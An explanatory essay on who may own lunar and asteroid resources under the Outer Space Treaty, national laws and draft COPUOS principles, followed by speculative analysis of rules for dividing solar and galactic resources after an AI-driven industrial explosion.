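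AI could help small delegations prepare for negotiations. Two diplomats with a good language model could read every working paper, compare drafts overnight and prepare questions on a mining fleet's safety limits, while remaining answerable to their government for what they said. Sending AI agents to negotiate in their place would be riskier. If 30 small countries relied on the same model and their positions drifted towards its defaults, the meeting's record would show 30 countries in agreement, even though the company that trained the model had more influence than any of them.

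## Allocating lunar and asteroid resources under existing law

A COPUOS working group is drafting non-binding principles on who may take material from the Moon and asteroids and what they owe everyone else, so small delegations already have a negotiation to prepare for. Current law consists of three short articles of the Outer Space Treaty, the 1979 Moon Agreement (which few states have joined) and a handful of national statutes. Two rival groups of states are planning bases near the same ice on the Moon.

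### What Articles I, II and IX require

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets every state explore and use space without discrimination, and guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Exploration and use must also benefit all countries, but lawyers disagree about whether this requires a miner to share anything. The UN General Assembly's 1996 declaration that states are free to decide how they cooperate suggests that any such duty is weak. On that reading, a company could argue that it satisfies Article I by publishing what it learns and selling oxygen to any buyer, although this would do little for a country that cannot afford a rover or the oxygen.

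Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by "any other means". A state that kept a base on a ridge for fifty years would gain no title to the ridge. The article does not mention material dug up and carried away.

Besides due regard and prior consultation, Article IX requires states to avoid harmful contamination. It also lets a state that fears interference from another's activity request consultation. It does not require consent, set a deadline for the talks, or specify what happens if they fail.

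If two states want the same patch of ice, both may go there, neither may claim it, and each must consider the other. The Outer Space Treaty does not give either state priority for arriving first, having greater need or pursuing a particular purpose. *Does International Space Law Permit the Prioritisation of Scientific Resource Activities* (Ünüvar, 2025) describes growing competition between research and commerce at the lunar south pole. Article I of the treaty protects the freedom of scientific investigation but does not give science priority over other uses.

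### Two readings of Article II

Lawyers who accept ownership of extracted material distinguish owning the ground from owning what is taken out of it. Article I allows states to use the Moon, and a right to use ice would be worth little if the user could not keep the water. States have also behaved as owners of what they brought home. The United States has kept most of the 382 kg of rock and soil from the Apollo landings, and the Soviet Union and China kept their own samples. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three tiny grains of Moon rock from the Soviet samples for $442,500.

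Lawyers who reject ownership rely on the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation "by any other means". They argue that a company's title to ice is worth something only if a state enforces it, and that a state granting such a title is deciding who may exclude everyone else from a piece of the Moon, which only a sovereign can do. They add that the lunar samples already collected prove little, because taking a few hundred kilograms for research left the deposits intact, while a mining fleet could remove everything that made a crater worth visiting.

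In July 2025 the working group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, circulated *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. It includes a proposal to describe space resources as "an integral part of outer space". This wording would support the view that the ban on appropriating outer space also covers resources such as ice.

The reading that permits extraction fits the wording of Article II better, since the article is about places and its drafters could easily have mentioned minerals. But supporters of this reading sometimes overstate how widely states accept it. The International Institute of Space Law's *Space Resources* claims an emerging consensus that extraction is lawful, even among states in the Moon Agreement. The European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* calls the question highly controversial among states and experts.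 The negotiations support the second view. As late as October 2025, there was no "common understanding" on a proposed sentence saying that extraction is not inherently appropriation, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). Some delegations may accept the legal point but withhold agreement on the sentence to get concessions in return.

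The permissive reading is harder to apply to small asteroids. In 2023 NASA gave TransAstra a contract for an inflatable bag that could envelop an object in space. A company that bags a ten-metre boulder and melts it down has extracted a resource. If the boulder counts as a celestial body, the company has also taken the whole body, but the treaty does not define the term.

### Fish, seabed minerals and mining claims

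Supporters of resource ownership often compare space mining with fishing on the high seas. No state may claim the high seas, yet a crew owns the fish it catches, so a ban on owning a place can coexist with ownership of what people take from it. The comparison is weaker as a guide to how much they may take. Fish can breed and replace the catch, but a crater's ice would not come back on any timescale that matters to a miner. A mining plant also stays on the deposit, unlike a trawler, which moves on. The law of the sea also obliges states to cooperate in conserving fish stocks, so it would be odd to use the comparison to support miners' rights without accepting similar duties.

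Opponents prefer to compare space resources to the minerals of the deep seabed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes seabed minerals beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority issues the contracts. A miner can own what it recovers, but only under the Authority's rules, which must provide for sharing the benefits. However, seabed miners' duties come from the treaty, not from a general principle about unowned places. The United States never joined the treaty and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. The Authority began work in 1994 and had still not finished its rules for commercial mining by the end of 2025.

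*Resource Extraction in Outer Space* considers a third parallel, the US General Mining Law of 1872, along with the old right of capture, under which whoever first takes control of a wild animal or a pool of oil owns it. The mining law could let prospectors stake claims on public land and keep rivals off them because the United States owned the land. Nobody can grant such claims on the Moon, so a prospector who finds ice gets no claim to it, and a competitor who reads the published results may dig there first.

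### The Moon Agreement, the national laws and the two blocs

The Moon Agreement came closest to settling by treaty how space resources should be allocated. Under Article 11, the Moon and its resources are the common heritage of mankind, and nobody may own the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place". The parties promise to set up an international regime when exploitation is about to become feasible. The regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those who contributed to the exploration. The agreement also covers asteroids and the other bodies of the solar system.

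The Moon Agreement does not ban mining. A party may take samples for science and use materials in reasonable amounts to support its scientific missions. The agreement bans ownership of natural resources "in place", which leaves room for owning ice after extraction. The parties have never set up the international regime that the agreement calls for to govern resource exploitation, and it is unclear what they may do commercially until they do. The United States, China and Russia have not joined.

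| Instrument | Date | Who takes part | Effect on extracted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Agreement | Adopted 1979, in force 1984 | 17 states after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024 | No ownership in place; a sharing regime to come |
| US Space Resource Exploration and Utilization Act | November 2015 | US citizens and companies | They may own, use and sell what they obtain |
| Luxembourg law | July 2017 | Companies with a Luxembourg authorisation | Space resources are capable of being owned |
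| UAE space law | 2019, replaced in 2023 | Operators with a UAE permit | The permit system covers acquiring and trading resources |
| Japan's space resources act | Passed June 2021, in force December 2021 | Operators with an approved plan | The operator owns what it extracts under the plan |
| Artemis Accords | October 2020 | 78 states by late October 2026 | Extraction is not inherently appropriation |
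| International Lunar Research Station | China-Russia memorandum, March 2021 | 13 countries | No published rule on ownership |

National laws differ in how much they require of the miner. The American act grants the right to extracted resources in a single sentence, subject to the country's international obligations, and disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg and Japan tie the right to a mission that the government has reviewed. Japan's government also publishes the main points of each approved plan, so other operators can learn where a miner plans to dig.

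A national statute cannot change a treaty, but it can affect how states interpret one. In *Can National Laws on Space Resources Serve as Evidence*, Ünüvar (2022) argues that international law supplies a vague principle, national laws give it a specific meaning, and the states that passed those laws then try to have that meaning accepted internationally. Israel, in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, considers the 2015 act important mainly as a sign of change in how space law is made and who makes it. However, four national laws are weak evidence of international agreement. Most states have no law on the subject, which may mean only that they lack the means to mine in space.

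Many more countries have accepted the American reading by signing the Artemis Accords. Eight governments signed on 13 October 2020, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026). Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to NASA (2026), and Vietnam the 78th later that month, according to MeteoWeb's *Spazio* (2026). The signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also agree to announce "safety zones", areas around an operation where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. A zone should match the hazard, change as the work changes and end when the work ends. The Accords are a political commitment rather than a treaty. Australia, one of the first eight signatories, also belongs to the Moon Agreement, so it accepts that extraction can be lawful and has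 promised to help build a regime for sharing the proceeds.

China and Russia lead the International Lunar Research Station, which is more a construction project than a legal one. Its partnership guide treats the use of local materials as a technology to develop. In an official position published by Xinhua in October 2026, China calls for equitable access to space, opposes "discriminatory and exclusive" arrangements and wants the UN to be the main channel for governing space. The statement does not address who owns extracted material. Russia has criticised the national laws, but China has less reason to commit itself while it plans to use the same ice.

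The US government's language on space has become bolder, but the law has not changed. On 3 November 2026 President Trump proclaimed the right of Americans to develop and settle the solar system under American law. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the proclamation contains no new directives. *Trump Announces Who Owns the Solar System* (Fakti.bg, 2026) adds that the proclamation places American activity within the country's international obligations, which include Article II.

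### The draft COPUOS principles

COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee announced a working group on space resources in June 2021, as Salmeri reported at the time. Accounts such as Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) date the group to 2022, when it was due to settle its five-year workplan. The plan, set out in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, is to collect information from 2023, draft principles in 2025 and 2026, and finish in 2027.

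Steven Freeland, then the group's vice-chair, wrote COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (27 March 2025). It has ten principles on subjects where delegations seemed broadly to agree, and a separate part for the provisions they did not agree on.

| Principle | What states should do under the March 2025 draft | Provisions without common understanding |
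|---|---|---|
| 1. International law | Follow the UN Charter, the Outer Space Treaty and other applicable treaties | None listed |
| 2. Access and non-appropriation | Keep all areas open; make no national claim | Extraction is not inherently appropriation |
| 3. Peaceful purposes | Use celestial bodies only peacefully | None listed |
| 4. Safety | Put human life first; help people in distress | States may set up temporary safety zones |
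| 5. Sustainability | Avoid contamination, debris and hazards; restore sites as far as practicable | Protect special areas; avoid depleting a site |
| 6. Science | Give priority to research that serves all humankind, and to mining that supports it | Other mining must not interfere with existing research |
| 7. Information | Report the nature, location and results of the work; share data | Report plans before starting |
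| 8. Coordination | Consider all states, including those that cannot yet mine; consult on request | Consult every state likely to suffer interference before starting |
| 9. Companies | Review, authorise and continuously supervise them | None listed |
| 10. Review | Revise the principles as activities develop | Work on benefit sharing, ownership and an international licensing body |

Delegations disagreed about details in the main part too. The July 2025 text has "shall" and "should" side by side in brackets, along with a proposed statement that the principles create no binding rights or obligations. The heading of the sixth principle gives "Prioritization", "Freedom" and "Involvement" of science as alternatives. In a crowded crater, a mining rover might have to wait for a research team if science has priority, but both may proceed if science is merely free.

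Some provisions would be hard to follow literally. No miner can restore an ice deposit to its original condition, and a duty to avoid depleting a site might mean leaving half of the ice or only a scientific sample. Under Principle 8, states should refrain from "intentional actions" that may cause harmful interference, a standard that fits people better than autonomous systems. If a rover blocks the only track because its software misjudged the width, its operator did not intend the interference. None of the ten principles covers a choice that a machine makes alone, so states would do better to ask for reasonable steps to prevent interference.

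Benefit sharing most clearly divides delegations whose countries have greater space capabilities from those whose countries have less. One proposal in the July text is for technology transfer, joint missions and UN arrangements to share benefits equitably. Another is for states to consider an international body to ensure compliance. A rival text emphasizes voluntary measures and predictability for investors. Not every country fits into one camp. Mexico, which has signed the Accords and is a party to the Moon Agreement, welcomed the first draft in 2025 while insisting on shared benefit and non-appropriation, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*.

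After several more versions, Freeland, by then the chair, issued a consolidated draft in September 2026. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the draft selects, combines or removes the earlier alternatives, and that states can still change it. The March 2025 wording is therefore a guide to what states have been arguing about, not to the current text. The group met on 24 September and may meet up to five more times before the Legal Subcommittee's session in April 2027. An April 2026 United Nations transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, records the aim of reaching consensus by 2027.

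If the group and then the full Committee agree, the General Assembly may adopt the text as a resolution. The resolution would not be binding, but it could help show what "due regard" means in practice, much as voluntary contact rules could help show what a careful satellite operator does. The group must also recommend further work, so the most likely compromise may be to adopt the general principles in 2027 and leave benefit sharing for later. States that want a share of the ice have reason to resist that compromise, because mining could begin before the later talks finish.

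### Two rovers at one crater

Suppose Starpath, licensed by the United States, and a Chinese company, licensed by China, both send rovers to the same crater. The United States has signed the Artemis Accords and China has not. The crater is 400 metres across and contains 500 tonnes of recoverable ice in one patch near the centre. Only one slope is gentle enough to drive down, and two rovers cannot safely dig within 100 metres of each other. These numbers are illustrative.

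Both companies may land. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives each state free access, so neither company needs the other's permission, though each needs its own government's. The duty of due regard still limits how they land. A lander's exhaust can throw grit over long distances, so landing beside a working rover would be hard to defend. A company should land well away and drive in. To plan this, each side needs to know where the other will be. At a 2025 meeting, Artemis Accords signatories discussed sharing launch dates, landing locations and the general nature of activities, according to NASA. China, which has not signed the Accords, would have to get this information through the UN or directly, but American law has restricted NASA's bilateral dealings with China since 2011.

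**Does a safety zone bind the other rover?** Suppose Starpath arrives first and the United States announces a safety zone with a 300-metre radius around the ice. The Accords do not bind non-signatories, as New Space Economy (2026) points out, and even signatories have promised only to coordinate inside a zone, not to stay out. China, a non-signatory, could therefore ignore the zone itself. But once it knows that a rover is digging there, it has reason to believe a second one could interfere, and Article IX then requires it to consult before its company goes in.

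The size of the zone also matters. A zone with a 300-metre radius covers about 0.28 square kilometres, more than twice the area of the crater. If the real hazard extends only 100 metres, China could reasonably argue that the zone is an attempt to appropriate the crater by occupation. A 100-metre zone would be easier to justify on safety grounds, but it would still cover all of the ice. China could also announce its own zone overlapping the American one, and the treaty has no rule for choosing between them.

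Nobody owns lunar ice while it is in the ground. When Starpath's rover puts ice in its tank, American law makes Starpath the owner. China does not have to accept an American statute as the final interpretation of Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, but a Chinese company still could not lawfully empty the tank, because the rover is American property under American jurisdiction. Possession therefore protects Starpath even where its title is uncertain. Ice that the rover has dug up and left in a heap is less secure, since it is no longer in place and not yet on board anything. If Starpath sold oxygen made from the ice to a buyer in Brazil and they disputed the title, a Brazilian court might have to interpret Article II.

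If Pakistan, a member of the Chinese-led station, had licensed the second rover, the Moon Agreement would also apply, because Pakistan is a party to it. Pakistan would have to explain how commercial digging fits its promise of a regime for sharing resources, but it could not hold the United States to that promise.

Rovers may have to settle a dispute over ice before their operators can intervene, because a rover deep in a polar crater may have no line of sight to Earth and no relay satellite overhead. Suppose both rovers reach the top of the slope during a six-hour gap in communication. Each can wait or go down and start digging. Assume that if only one goes down, it gets all the ice, because nobody can safely move the rover later. If both go down, they collide, and each loses the equivalent of 300 tonnes of ice. If both wait, their operators split the ice.

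| | Chinese rover waits | Chinese rover goes |
|---|---|---|
| Starpath's rover waits | 250 tonnes each | Starpath 0, Chinese company 500 |
| Starpath's rover goes | Starpath 500, Chinese company 0 | Each loses the equivalent of 300 |

If a company's rover always waits, its rival gains by going, even though waiting is the sensible default for a single rover. If each company wants as much ice as possible and neither knows what the other has programmed, the stable outcome in which both use the same strategy is for each rover to go about 45 percent of the time. If p is the chance that the other rover goes, waiting yields an average of 250 × (1 − p) tonnes and going yields 500 × (1 − p) − 300 × p. These are equal when p is about 0.45. The rovers would then collide in about 21 percent of meetings, and each company would expect about 136 tonnes, compared with 250 if both waited.

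The two governments could remove the reason to go first by agreeing beforehand that ice taken during a communication gap counts against the taker's half. Better route planning would not remove it. Under the agreement, a rover that went alone would end up with 250 tonnes, the same as if it had waited, and would have risked a collision without gaining any extra ice. This proposal depends on both companies reporting honestly how much they dig. It would also bind only those two states, so a third country's rover could still drive in, because neither government can sign away anyone else's access.

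Without such an agreement, each rover should stop at the top of the slope, broadcast its position and wait to dig until a person can answer. The rovers might safely settle who uses the track first, but not who gets the deposit. If one goes ahead anyway, its state is still responsible under Article VI, even though software made the choice.

### Investment and the advantage of arriving first

Supporters of permissive rules argue that nobody will pay to look for ice that they might not be allowed to keep. The Belfer Center warns that companies may miss out on investment without a stable legal basis for owning resources. ESIL also reports that investors want legal certainty, and cites an estimate by Asterank, an asteroid database, that mining the ten most cost-effective asteroids would bring a profit of $1.5 trillion. That figure deserves little weight because a large new supply of metal would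 lower the prices on which such profits depend. EJIL: Talk!'s *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?* notes that mining a few large asteroids could change world markets for some raw materials.

Certainty about ownership does help, but a fixed royalty or a 20-year limit on a site would be just as predictable as an unlimited right to take resources. The record also suggests that the law has not been the main obstacle. Ownership may be necessary for investment but not enough to attract it. The asteroid-mining company Planetary Resources was covered by the American act from 2015 and had public money from Luxembourg from 2016, but it ran short of funds and another company bought it in 2018. Interlune's purchase agreements for helium-3 are better evidence for the permissive side, since buyers would be unlikely to sign them if they expected the seller to have no title.

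Critics reply that permissive rules reward whoever arrives first. In the crater, a one-day lead could decide who gets 500 tonnes of ice, and the few countries able to arrive early are already powerful. Steer warns in *Why current space race could turn fatal* that whoever can access and dominate the Moon's resources will have a major strategic advantage. A race also gives operators a reason to launch machines before testing them properly and to let software take risks that a person would refuse.

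The usual answer is that early miners earn their advantage by taking risks that later miners avoid. They pay for failed landers and searches of dry craters, and others learn from the results. This supports some reward for going first, but not necessarily the whole deposit.

The royalty a miner could pay and still expect a profit depends on its chance of success. Suppose prospecting costs $200 million and has a 50 percent chance of finding usable ice. If it does, mining costs another $300 million and the product sells for $1 billion. The expected profit is half of $1 billion, minus $200 million, minus half of $300 million, or $150 million. A 10 percent royalty on sales would cut this to $100 million, and a 30 percent royalty would reduce it to zero. If the chance of success were only 40 percent, the expected profit would be $80 million before any royalty, and a 20 percent royalty would reduce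 it to zero.

A regulator who set a royalty rate before mining began would be guessing. A low initial royalty that rises with profits would be safer, as would a limit on how much of a deposit one operator may take before others get a turn. Autonomous systems could also follow a quantity limit more easily, because a rover can weigh what it digs and stop when it reaches the limit, without having to judge what would benefit all countries.

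## Choosing a rule for dividing resources on a much larger scale

A limit of 250 tonnes of ice per rover would do little to restrain an industry whose machines built more machines. Some researchers expect such an industry within decades, if AI learns to do nearly all the work people now do in mines, factories and laboratories. It would use the Sun's energy and the metal of whole planets, and current law barely covers how to divide them. The industry is speculative, and the rules for it are still only proposals.

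### Why sunlight could become the main prize

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in ten years. They expect an "industrial explosion" to follow. Today, extra machines add less and less to an economy unless there are also more people to run and repair them. If robots could do that work, factories could build robots, power stations and more factories, and the number of each could keep doubling until materials or energy ran short.

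MacAskill and Moorhouse give two rough estimates of the speed of growth. In one, automated factories take two years to copy themselves and three-quarters of them work on copying, so their number doubles about every two and a half years. In the other, a $100,000 robot works five times the hours of a person on a $50,000 salary, costs $25,000 a year to run, and pays for itself in less than six months. The second estimate fits early robots better than later ones, because robot labour would get cheaper as robots became common. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they cannot tell how fast growth would be at its peak.

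Earth could support much of this growth. By one calculation, solar panels on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could raise human energy use a hundredfold. With today's panels, that would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as geologists have found or expect to find in usable deposits, so builders would have to mine poorer rock or use other materials. Heat sets a firmer limit. If fusion plants released half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees.

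The limit in space is far higher. Based on Earth's size and distance from the Sun, the Sun emits about 2.2 billion times the power that reaches Earth. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give Earth's fraction as "two-billionths", which is about four times too high.) Solar farms that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work would supply over a billion times the energy people use now. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in about 30 years, and one that doubled every two and a half years would take about 75.

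With steady doubling, the problem would also be hard to notice until late. If an industry doubled its use of sunlight every year, seven-eighths of the supply would still be unused three years before it ran out, and a government could reasonably think it had plenty of time. Nobody knows whether such doubling is possible in space, where no robot has yet dug soil in bulk.

### Whether a head start would become permanent

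MacAskill and Moorhouse compare space to land. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and the modern Russian state still draws power from that land. A country or company that reached the resources of the solar system first could likewise turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. It could do this without fighting anyone or taking anything that others already owned. Rivals would still have to climb out of Earth's gravity, and an industry already in space could make that harder.

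Suppose two actors each start with one unit of industrial capacity and double it every year, but one starts three years before the other. Each claims whatever its machines can use until nothing is left. The leader has eight units when the follower starts, and the ratio stays at eight to one because both grow at the same rate. The leader therefore ends with eight-ninths of the resources. The table gives the leader's final share for other head starts and speeds.

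| Head start | Capacity doubles every year | Capacity doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 57% |
| 3 years | 89% | 70% |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 94% |

A follower that grew faster could catch up, but perhaps too late. If the follower doubled every 0.9 years and the leader every year, it would catch up 30 years after the leader started. By then the leader would have grown about a billionfold, and there might be little left to claim.

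MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an example in which growth speeds up, so that an economy's size at time t is e raised to the power t². An economy one time unit ahead of its rival is about 20 times as large at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2. If growth followed this pattern, the table would understate the leader's share.

The main reply is that a lead this large would already have been decisive on Earth. Anyone whose AI could build industry across the solar system would probably also have better weapons, strategy and cyberattacks, and could easily reach their rivals' launch sites. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to concentrate power, and most of them, such as a loyal automated army, do not depend on space. Permanent dominance from space is also doubtful for practical reasons. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* cites the difficulty of sending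 power and data over planetary distances and the constant damage from radiation.

The reply is convincing if one side's AI is far ahead, but weaker if two rivals have similar AI and deter each other with nuclear weapons, because neither can then win on Earth and a growing advantage in energy could upset the balance. A rule for dividing space therefore matters most between rivals who are fairly evenly matched on Earth.

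### Seven rules and how each one fails

| Rule | Who gains | What someone must enforce | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | Whoever launches first | Respect for existing claims | A wasteful race ends with one dominant owner |
| Equal shares per person | Poor and populous countries | One share each, safe from seizure | People sell cheaply, or multiply to get more |
| Auction | The rich, and whoever receives the proceeds | Payment, and exclusion of those who did not pay | Early prices are tiny, or bidders collude |
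| Lottery | Random winners | An honest draw with one ticket each | A few winners can dominate everyone else |
| Temporary leases | Current users, then later generations | Departure when the lease ends | The tenant becomes too strong to evict |
| Levy on holdings | People who hold little | Honest measurement and collection | Large owners hide assets or refuse to pay |
| Moratorium | Latecomers and perhaps future people | A ban that covers everyone | One cheat takes everything |

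First possession needs the least administration and is roughly what would happen if states agreed on nothing, but it rewards speed over care. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that competitors might burn much of the resource to reach more of it sooner. The race would also favour groups that want only to acquire and consume. Forethought is unsure how large the waste would be, because nobody knows how quickly a civilisation could use up a star's energy to speed up its probes.

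Equal division gives very different results depending on who is included. If the two actors in the example split everything equally, the leader's share falls from 89 to 50 percent and the follower's rises from 11 to 50. If the leader is instead a country of 340 million people, the follower a country of 1.4 billion, and everything is split equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, the leader's citizens get about 4 percent, the follower's get 17, and everyone else, who launched nothing, gets 79.

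A leader might still agree to share. *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill's essay for Forethought, argues that 80 percent of a vast fortune is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. Almost nobody could make use of the last fifth, so it is not worth a 20 percent risk of getting nothing. This gives the leader a good reason to make a deal with a rival who might otherwise win, but no reason to share with most of the world's people, who pose no threat to it.

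The Milky Way has an estimated 100 to 400 billion stars, or roughly 12 to 50 for each person alive now. Giving everyone the same number could still leave shares very unequal, because about three-quarters of the stars are red dwarfs, which are much dimmer than the Sun, and distances from Earth range from four light years to more than 50,000. A fair division would have to account for energy and distance as well as number.

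Someone must also decide who counts as a person. With 100 billion claimants, including people not yet born, the share falls to between one and four stars each. If digital minds could copy themselves and each copy got a share, the mind that copied itself fastest would get the most. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this problem for voting, and it also applies to property. Treating all copies as a single claimant would help for a while, but copies that lived apart for a century might no longer have much in common.

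An auction would raise money for public purposes and give each resource to the bidder who expected to get the most from it. It works badly for remote resources. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $1 trillion in 500 years is worth about $25 today. If each star yielded $1 trillion after 500 years, someone with $1 billion could buy 40 million of them. The price would depend on bidders' impatience and very little on what the stars were worth to the people who eventually lived there. Auctions suit lunar ice or crowded orbits better, because buyers can use these within a few years.

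A lottery gives everyone the same chance without dividing the resource into tiny pieces. If the Galaxy were divided into 8,000 lots, each would hold at least 12 million stars, and about one person in a million would win. The draw would be fair, but it could leave resources as unequally divided as a conquest would. Smaller lots would reduce the inequality, until the lottery was nearly the same as equal shares. A lottery is most useful for something that people cannot sensibly divide, such as the best site for a station.

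Leases work better for sunlight than for metal, because a tenant can return a sunlit orbit in good condition but not an asteroid that it has melted down. A tenant that doubled its capacity every year would be about a million times larger at the end of a 20-year lease, and perhaps too large to evict. The landlord might therefore do better to end the lease once the tenant had grown by a set amount.

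A levy lets owners keep their claims but redistributes some of the proceeds. Suppose that, after the two actors have claimed everything, each pays 2 percent of its holdings every year into a fund that they divide equally. The leader's share falls from 89 to about 69 percent after 35 years and keeps falling towards half. *Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that sharing everything would leave little reason to reach the resources, and suggests rules for especially large windfalls instead. To value a place that nobody had visited, the collector could tax owners on a price they named themselves and require them to sell to anyone who offered it. But a levy works only if somebody can make the largest owner pay, which would be particularly hard in distant star systems.

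The best case for a moratorium is moral uncertainty. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that almost every past society made serious moral errors, and that settling space could spread our own errors irreversibly. We would lose relatively little by waiting. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause would last years or decades.

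A moratorium postpones the division without settling who gets what. If both actors kept growing on Earth in the meantime, the leader would still be eight times as large when the ban ended, and first possession would give it the same eight-ninths. States would need to agree on the next rule before the moratorium began, while the leader still had some reason to bargain. Leases of sunlight with a modest levy, shared among everyone, would be a sensible choice because people could correct them later much more easily than they could take back outright grants of stars.

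### Limits, approvals and triggers

MacAskill's essay proposes ways to delay large-scale extraction and settlement. States could ban the ownership or use of certain types or quantities of space resources, or require multilateral approval before anyone claimed or used them. That approval could come from a UN vote, for example, though MacAskill does not name a body. Softer options include non-binding agreements and shared norms. He calls all of these ideas lightly vetted and expects many to turn out misguided.

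The limits could cover objects sent into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or anything beyond it. MacAskill suggests that new space laws require international agreement before anyone can travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. Another version would allow such trips only if inspectors had verified that their purpose was scientific. Few governments would fight hard over either rule today, since none expects to send anything to another star soon.

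Some limits could take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's or once an "intelligence explosion" begins, meaning a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. A country leading in AI would have every reason to deny that an intelligence explosion had started. The economic trigger is easier to check, but it depends heavily on what counts as the space economy. The world economy is worth roughly $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of more than $1 trillion by 2040. Satellite broadband and television could therefore trigger the limits before anyone has mined anything in space. A better trigger would count only materials and energy that people obtain beyond Earth.

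The trigger would also leave little time to negotiate. An industry that had reached 1 percent of Earth's economy and doubled every year would match today's entire economy in less than seven years. COPUOS will have spent about five years on non-binding principles for space resources if it finishes on schedule in 2027. Governments would therefore have to agree on the full text beforehand and leave only the starting date open.

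MacAskill also wants major new laws to expire unless lawmakers renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

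Expiry is risky here because the strongest party gains power while the law is in force and can then refuse to renew it. MacAskill suggests measuring the term by the amount of computation done instead of by the calendar. The term would then end sooner if AI sped up, but governments would need an honest count of everyone's computing. Keeping the old limits in force until the parties agreed on new ones would be safer, but it would make a bad rule harder to remove.

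### Tradable claims to the stars

*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains a more ambitious proposal. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, discussed how the two countries might agree to slow down.

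Under a supplement to the scenario, people would receive property claims to space resources and could trade them. Forethought quotes the supplement's suggestion that every probe to another star carry a superintelligent guard to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. The plan would also protect some basic rights everywhere. A discussion of *AI 2040* quotes the supplement's acknowledgment that an advanced superintelligence might have to work out "the precise bounds" of torture and slavery.

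*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* welcomes the scenario's future as better than nearly any other, but objects that it turns the wealth people happened to hold before AGI into permanent rights over the cosmos. In the scenario, people with assets on Earth buy other people's galaxies, and the sellers' descendants can never catch up. The paper accepts that even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards. A bigger house soon stops mattering, but more energy might make longer lives possible, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

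The critic reports two reasons for the scenario's design. The first is that redistributing existing wealth has little political support, whereas sharing out unclaimed resources takes nothing from anyone. The second is a concern that people who expected bargaining power to decide the division would spend the most dangerous years competing for position instead of reducing risk. Settling the rule early could prevent that. The critic replies that tradable claims create the same incentive. If money can buy galaxies later, people have a reason to acquire as much money as possible now and to oppose any safety measure that delays their profits.

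Whether people can sell their claims is a choice, and experience on Earth suggests that allowing sales would have large effects. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small number of owners controlled much of industry. Ownership of stars would probably become concentrated too, since most people would accept a house today in exchange for a claim to light that nobody could use for centuries.

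The obvious remedy is to ban sales, but the ban would also have to cover thousand-year leases and loans secured on the claim, or buyers would use those instead. It would also prevent some exchanges that would leave both sides better off. The paper already considers a waiting period before people may sell, and handing out resources in stages, with a tenth now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium.

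The critic suggests dividing space in stages, by distance, starting with everything within 1,000 light years. That region holds very roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 or so people, and would leave more than 99.9 percent of the Galaxy for later decisions. Mistakes in the first round could then be corrected later, unless its winners became strong enough to control the next round. Combining stages with a long waiting period would answer much of the criticism without affecting anyone's wealth on Earth, so adding both to the proposal would sacrifice little.

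### Whether rules made now would last

80,000 Hours bases its case for early rules on the example of founding constitutions. The US Constitution has survived a nearly 90-fold increase in the country's population and has continued to reinforce commitments to democracy and free speech. A founding document for space might shape settlements in the same way. Ordinary regulation can also persist. According to a comment on *Space governance problem profile*, the Federal Aviation Administration might one day oversee human flights to Mars, and its norms could influence settlement further out.

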